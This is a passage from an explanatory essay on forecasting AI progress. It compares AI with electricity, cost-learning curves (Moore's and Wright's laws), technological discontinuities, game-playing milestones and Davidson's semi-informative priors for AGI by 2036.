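Finally, AI may matter before it has spread widely. Technologies appear in national statistics only after many firms use them, but atomic bombs had major effects in August 1945, when the United States had only a few. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that benefits and risks arise more when people deploy AI than when they develop it. But a company that uses a model for its own research, as leading AI companies now do, has deployed it even if it hasn't sold it to anyone.

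Scott Alexander, who worked on AI 2027, pressed Narayanan and Kapoor on the possibility that AI will speed up its own improvement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* answers that this would not remove the external bottlenecks, and that researchers were nowhere near achieving it. In a footnote, though, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. AI companies' own reports from 2026 make that look less remote than it did when the guide was written.

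### Which forecasts this comparison supports

General-purpose technologies are a fairly good reference class for AI's economic effects. Their records measure the right outcomes, which are productivity and the amount of work a technology does. Some of the causes behind those outcomes also apply to AI. Programmers who write far more code with AI but release only slightly more software are like the factory owner who put an electric motor on the old drive shafts. AI should spread faster than electricity did, because it mostly doesn't have to wait for buildings to wear out.

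The comparison has also had a few successes. In 1989, David used electricity to argue that gains from computers were coming, and they came within a decade. Comin and Hobijn reported in 2008 that adoption lags had shortened. This pattern also held for mobile networks that were not in their data, but it failed for solar power and electric cars.

A forecast based on electricity is very imprecise. AI assisted about 6% of American work hours in spring 2026, and electricity drove nearly 5% of factory machinery around 1900. Electricity took about 19 more years to reach half. At the same pace, AI would reach half of work hours around 2045. But electricity took some 16 years to reach its 1900 share, while generative AI took about three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to reach 6%. If AI kept spreading that much faster, it would reach half of work hours around 2030. The two measures aren't equivalent,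 because a motor drove its machine completely, while an "assisted" hour may include only one quick question.

We can't tell from either date when an AI will first be able to do a given job, because Comin and Hobijn measure from the invention and David measures from a time when motors already worked. Steam is the exception, because much of its delay came from the engines themselves. Watt patented a much more efficient engine 57 years after Newcomen's, and nobody could have predicted that interval from how quickly mine owners bought Newcomen's engines.

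## Performance trends, game-playing machines and research goals as comparisons

A forecaster in 1750 couldn't have predicted from sales of Newcomen steam engines when a better engine would appear. Records of how much water an engine lifted per ton of coal would have been more useful, because they measure the engine's performance rather than its adoption. Similar records exist for many technologies, and they are a closer comparison for AI capability than any count of users.

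### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed this to every two years. Economists now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the rate of improvement. If μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in seven years.

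Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936. In his version, cost depends on cumulative production, which is the number of units that makers have ever built:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how much cost falls with experience. If w is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Suppose a product costs $100 when its makers have built 1,000 of them:

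- At 2,000 units it costs $80, at 4,000 it costs $64 and at 8,000 it costs $51.
- If cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost falls by a little over 10% a year. Moore's law with μ at 0.11 gives the same prices.
- Now suppose that yearly output stops growing once the total reaches 8,000. Makers are then adding about 2,340 units a year, so the next doubling takes 3.4 years and the one after it takes 6.8. Under Moore's law the cost still falls to $41 in two years, but under Wright's law it takes 3.4.

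The two rules disagree only when the growth rate of production changes. This matters for AI because under Wright's law a saturated market would slow improvement. This link is the closest thing to a mechanism connecting an adoption curve with a product's quality or cost.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and computer memory. They fitted each formula to the data available up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with the actual costs in later years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, so they dropped it.

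The two laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes them equivalent. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Past data therefore can't show which law would hold if AI companies stopped expanding. They are still expanding very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending on computing power at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

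### How quickly cost forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, worked out how far to trust a Moore's-law forecast. They assumed that each year's cost changes by the technology's usual percentage plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. They then made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies whose costs had reliably fallen. Each forecast used only six years of earlier data. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error is

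K × √(τ + τ²/m)

on a logarithmic scale, where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from having estimated the trend on limited data.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their cost had fallen by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15 and 33 years of data:

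- Ten more years at that rate gives $0.30 in 2023.
- The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √13, or 0.54, which is a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.
- In practice a bad year tends to follow a bad year, and errors were larger than the simple version predicts. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives a factor of about 2.1.
- The 95% range is therefore from about $0.07 to $1.29.

Panels cost somewhat less than $0.30 by 2023, well inside the forecast range. The range is very wide, but its width is justified, because the forecast errors across all the technologies closely matched the corrected formula. Beyond about eleven years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast. No other class of evidence in this comparison has such a good record.

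### The price of AI

The rates of improvement differ enormously between technologies. All but the last row of this table come from Farmer and Lafond's data.

| Technology | Yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +14% | none, because the cost rose |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
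| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| AI at a fixed test score | −92% | 3 months |

For AI, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Single examples vary widely around that average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Other estimates also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of about threefold a year on a competition mathematics exam and others of up to a thousandfold, depending on the level of performance.

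At the 13-fold rate, a job that costs $1,000 with today's best model would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly reports that freely downloadable models that run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. People who expect cost to hold back the spread of AI for decades have to explain why these trends would stop soon.

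The error would be large, though. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. Extrapolating their fitted line far beyond its data, to AI's rate of improvement, gives a typical shock of about sevenfold in a single year. If the forecast is $6 in two years, then 50 cents or $60 would not be surprising.

A more serious objection is that cost trends only describe tasks a machine can already do. Nobody can chart the price of a task that no model has completed, so the trend can't predict when a model will first succeed. Comparing costs over time also requires the unit being priced to stay the same. Farmer and Lafond worry about this for television sets, which improved greatly while the data counted only the price of a set. For AI the unit is a test score, which can overstate how well a cheap model does real work.

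### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

In 2005 the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance mostly stayed flat for long periods and then jumped. It did not follow the single S-curve that ownership follows and that many people expect of performance too. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for almost 20 years while a rival, arc-discharge lighting, improved every few years and overtook it. Gas discharge then improved sharply and regained the lead. An S-curve fitted during the plateau would have wrongly implied that gas discharge had reached its limit.

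Sood, James and colleagues (*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, 2012) turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of the next improvement and how long it will take to arrive. Across 25 technologies in six markets, it forecast better than the Bass model, another standard S-curve and Moore's law. They also found that newer technologies improve faster than older ones. But their data are weaker evidence against smooth progress than they seem, because any record of the best product so far stays flat until a better product arrives. METR's time horizons also rise in steps, one model at a time, and over several years the steps look like a smooth exponential.

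How often are the steps very large? AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured jumps in years of ordinary progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and somebody beat it by 200 units, that is a jump of about a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, among them bridge spans, book production and the power of explosives:

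- 20 of the trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more, and 15 had one worth a century or more.
- Only ten events produced a century-sized jump that clearly broke with a well-defined earlier trend.
- Jumps of this last kind occurred about once per thousand years of data, which would be roughly a 1% chance per decade for any one trend.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true rate for technology in general is probably lower.

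Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for causes of the ten large jumps. Nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times as powerful per kilogram as any earlier explosive, drew on a newly discovered source of energy and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. An intercontinental missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one with enough range, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace points out that somebody who tracked the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, which makes it the more instructive case.

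The same could happen with AI. A firm can't leave an agent alone with its accounts until the agent almost never makes a serious mistake. Steady gains in reliability could therefore have little effect for years, then a large and sudden one when reliability passes that threshold.

The size of a jump depends heavily on how people measure it. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating, which fits the earlier data better. The first transatlantic telegraph was two thousand years ahead of the trend for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A commenter on the forum post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people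 can make a historical break disappear by choosing a metric and time window that suit their story.

Measuring jumps in years of progress is particularly misleading for AI. When AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest in 2012, it cut the best error rate to 16%, from 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. That was about four years' progress in one, so AI Impacts did not count it as a ten-year jump, although researchers rebuilt their field around it. By METR's latest estimate, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would take a model from tasks that last a week to tasks that last 200 million years. The small number of ten-year jumps in ships and bridges is therefore no reason to expect that AI progress will bring no important surprises.

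### Machines that passed people at games

Board games have the longest records of machines catching up with people, and these records track the right outcome because they date machine performance against a human standard. The dates below come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020).

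| Game | First program | Beginner level | Level of the best human | Years from beginner to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 (first complete program) | 1957 | 1997 (won a match) to 2006 (higher rating) | 40 to 49 |
| Go | 1968 | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

AI improved faster at other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) reports that AI took about twenty years to reach high professional level at the video game StarCraft, and three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at sorting photographs into categories.

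Scott Alexander had argued that AI would pass from the least to the most capable humans almost at once, because people differ from each other far less than they differ from mice. In *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse*, he found Grace's evidence of gradual progress in these records very convincing. If AI reached an ordinary person's level at office work around 2023, the pace of progress in the three games implies that it will match the best professionals between the 2050s and the early 2070s.

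That forecast already looks much too slow for competition mathematics, where AI went from scoring about 7% on the MATH test to Olympiad gold in four years.

The starting point explains part of the difference. Go programs reached the level of a strong amateur by about 2011 and beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Counting from strong amateur level instead of beginner level shortens the time to beat a champion from more than thirty years to five. A chess computer earned a master's rating in 1983, fourteen years before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Money matters too, because small teams wrote most of the early programs on slow machines, while AI companies now spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing power.

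Chess also offers evidence against a ceiling at human level. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. The best program gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, when it passed the best human. It then gained about 47 a year until 2020. By then it was 676 points above the highest rating any person had ever reached, so that person could expect to score 2%. Machines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, which makes the comparison rough. But nothing in the record slowed down at the level of the best human, and anyone who expects AI to level off there needs a reason that didn't apply to chess.

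Games do leave out most of what makes other work difficult. The rules are complete, the aim never changes, and the result is known within hours. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game, whereas a manager who makes a bad hire may find out a year later and never learn how the other candidate would have done. Draughts was even solved in 2007, when researchers worked out perfect play from the opening position, which leads to a draw. Medicine and software have no such end point. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* adds that the games are alike enough that they could all be exceptions.

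Some of these objections suggest slower progress, and others suggest faster progress. Games were easy to learn from, so other work might take longer. But programs had to learn each game almost from nothing, while a language model starts with most of what people have written, so it might learn other work faster. AI has improved fastest on the programming and mathematics tasks most like games, where a program can check the answer.

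### Research goals and Davidson's method

The comparisons so far need a measurable quantity, and nobody has a good measure of the distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI without one. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagined somebody who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

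An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. It gives the first trial a 50% chance. After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 is 20%. But the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of 1956. Big research projects rarely succeed that quickly, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower probability.

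If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures his preferred version gives the next trial a chance of 1/(N + n). The chance of success somewhere in the next k trials works out as

k / (N + n + k − 1)

With N at 300, n at 64 and k at 16, the estimate is 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 years without success hardly change it, because someone who expected the project to take centuries isn't surprised by them. The estimate is 8.9% with N at 100 and 1.5% with N at 1,000.

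Almost everything therefore depends on N, which Davidson chose with four reference classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes with a median time of 75 years, and suggested a value of about 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist. He considered this the most relevant class.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. These are so rare that the chance in any year should be below 1/130.
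- Ambitious technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020. Unless the value is below about 1/100, the same method would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. The data here are the best of the four, but he thought the resemblance to AGI was the weakest.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all of the arguments fairly weak. The first class leaves out fields that didn't succeed, just as charts of successful gadgets leave out failed ones. He lowered his estimate to allow for this.

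### Counting researchers or computing power

Sixty-four years of research by a handful of people is not the same as 64 years of research by thousands. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. He assumed that a typical research field grows by 4.3% a year, and that AI had grown by about 11%. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field:

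- The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years, all of them failures.
- The 16 years to 2036 count as about 40.
- The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8%.

The extra failures lower the forecast, and the extra future trials raise it by more, so it nearly doubles.

His third version counts 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest training run. Based on his assumptions about prices and spending, that computing power doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020. To compare it with research effort, he used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for one image test 44-fold in seven years. He concluded that about five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of researcher-years. The result is 7% if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He raised his central figure to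 15% by giving half the weight to the view that AGI was impossible until computers were powerful enough to run something like a brain for two weeks, in which case most of the early failures don't count.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
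| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighted the three versions equally, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

The forecast cannot be judged before 2036 unless AGI arrives sooner. But one of its assumptions has already failed. Davidson called $100 million a conservative figure for the largest training run in 2036, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

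A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection and compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After the first few decades, the two models agreed to within a factor of two. His results depend more on the value of N than on whether research consists of separate trials.

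A much bigger problem is that the method doesn't account for how good AI has become. If no system yet meets Davidson's definition, the calendar version now has 70 failures with ten years to go, and the chance of AGI by 2036 has dropped to 10/379, or 2.6%. Over the same six years, AI went from GPT-3 to finishing tasks that take skilled people a working week. Davidson listed this weakness himself, although in 2021 he thought it made his near-term forecasts too high, since the systems of the day were so far from AGI. He offered the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and there is now a great deal of it.

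### When the technology does the research

Chess programs and solar panels have not designed their own successors, but AI companies now use AI in their research. The companies disagree about how much it helps.

Davidson's researcher version gives a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose AI's work counts as research effort, and the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every year from 2027. Each doubling is worth about 16 ordinary years of research, so the decade to 2036 would contain the equivalent of 165 ordinary years instead of 25. With the same first-trial probability and past failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from 5% to 26%.

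The calculation probably overstates the effect. It treats an hour of AI research as equal to an hour of human research, but human researchers have usually gained laboratories and computers as their numbers grew. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

The closest precedent for a technology that helps to improve itself is the computer, which engineers have used to design better chips for decades. The cost of transistors still fell at a fairly steady rate, perhaps because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. Such feedback can therefore occur without explosive progress. But Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for spans of fifty years or less.
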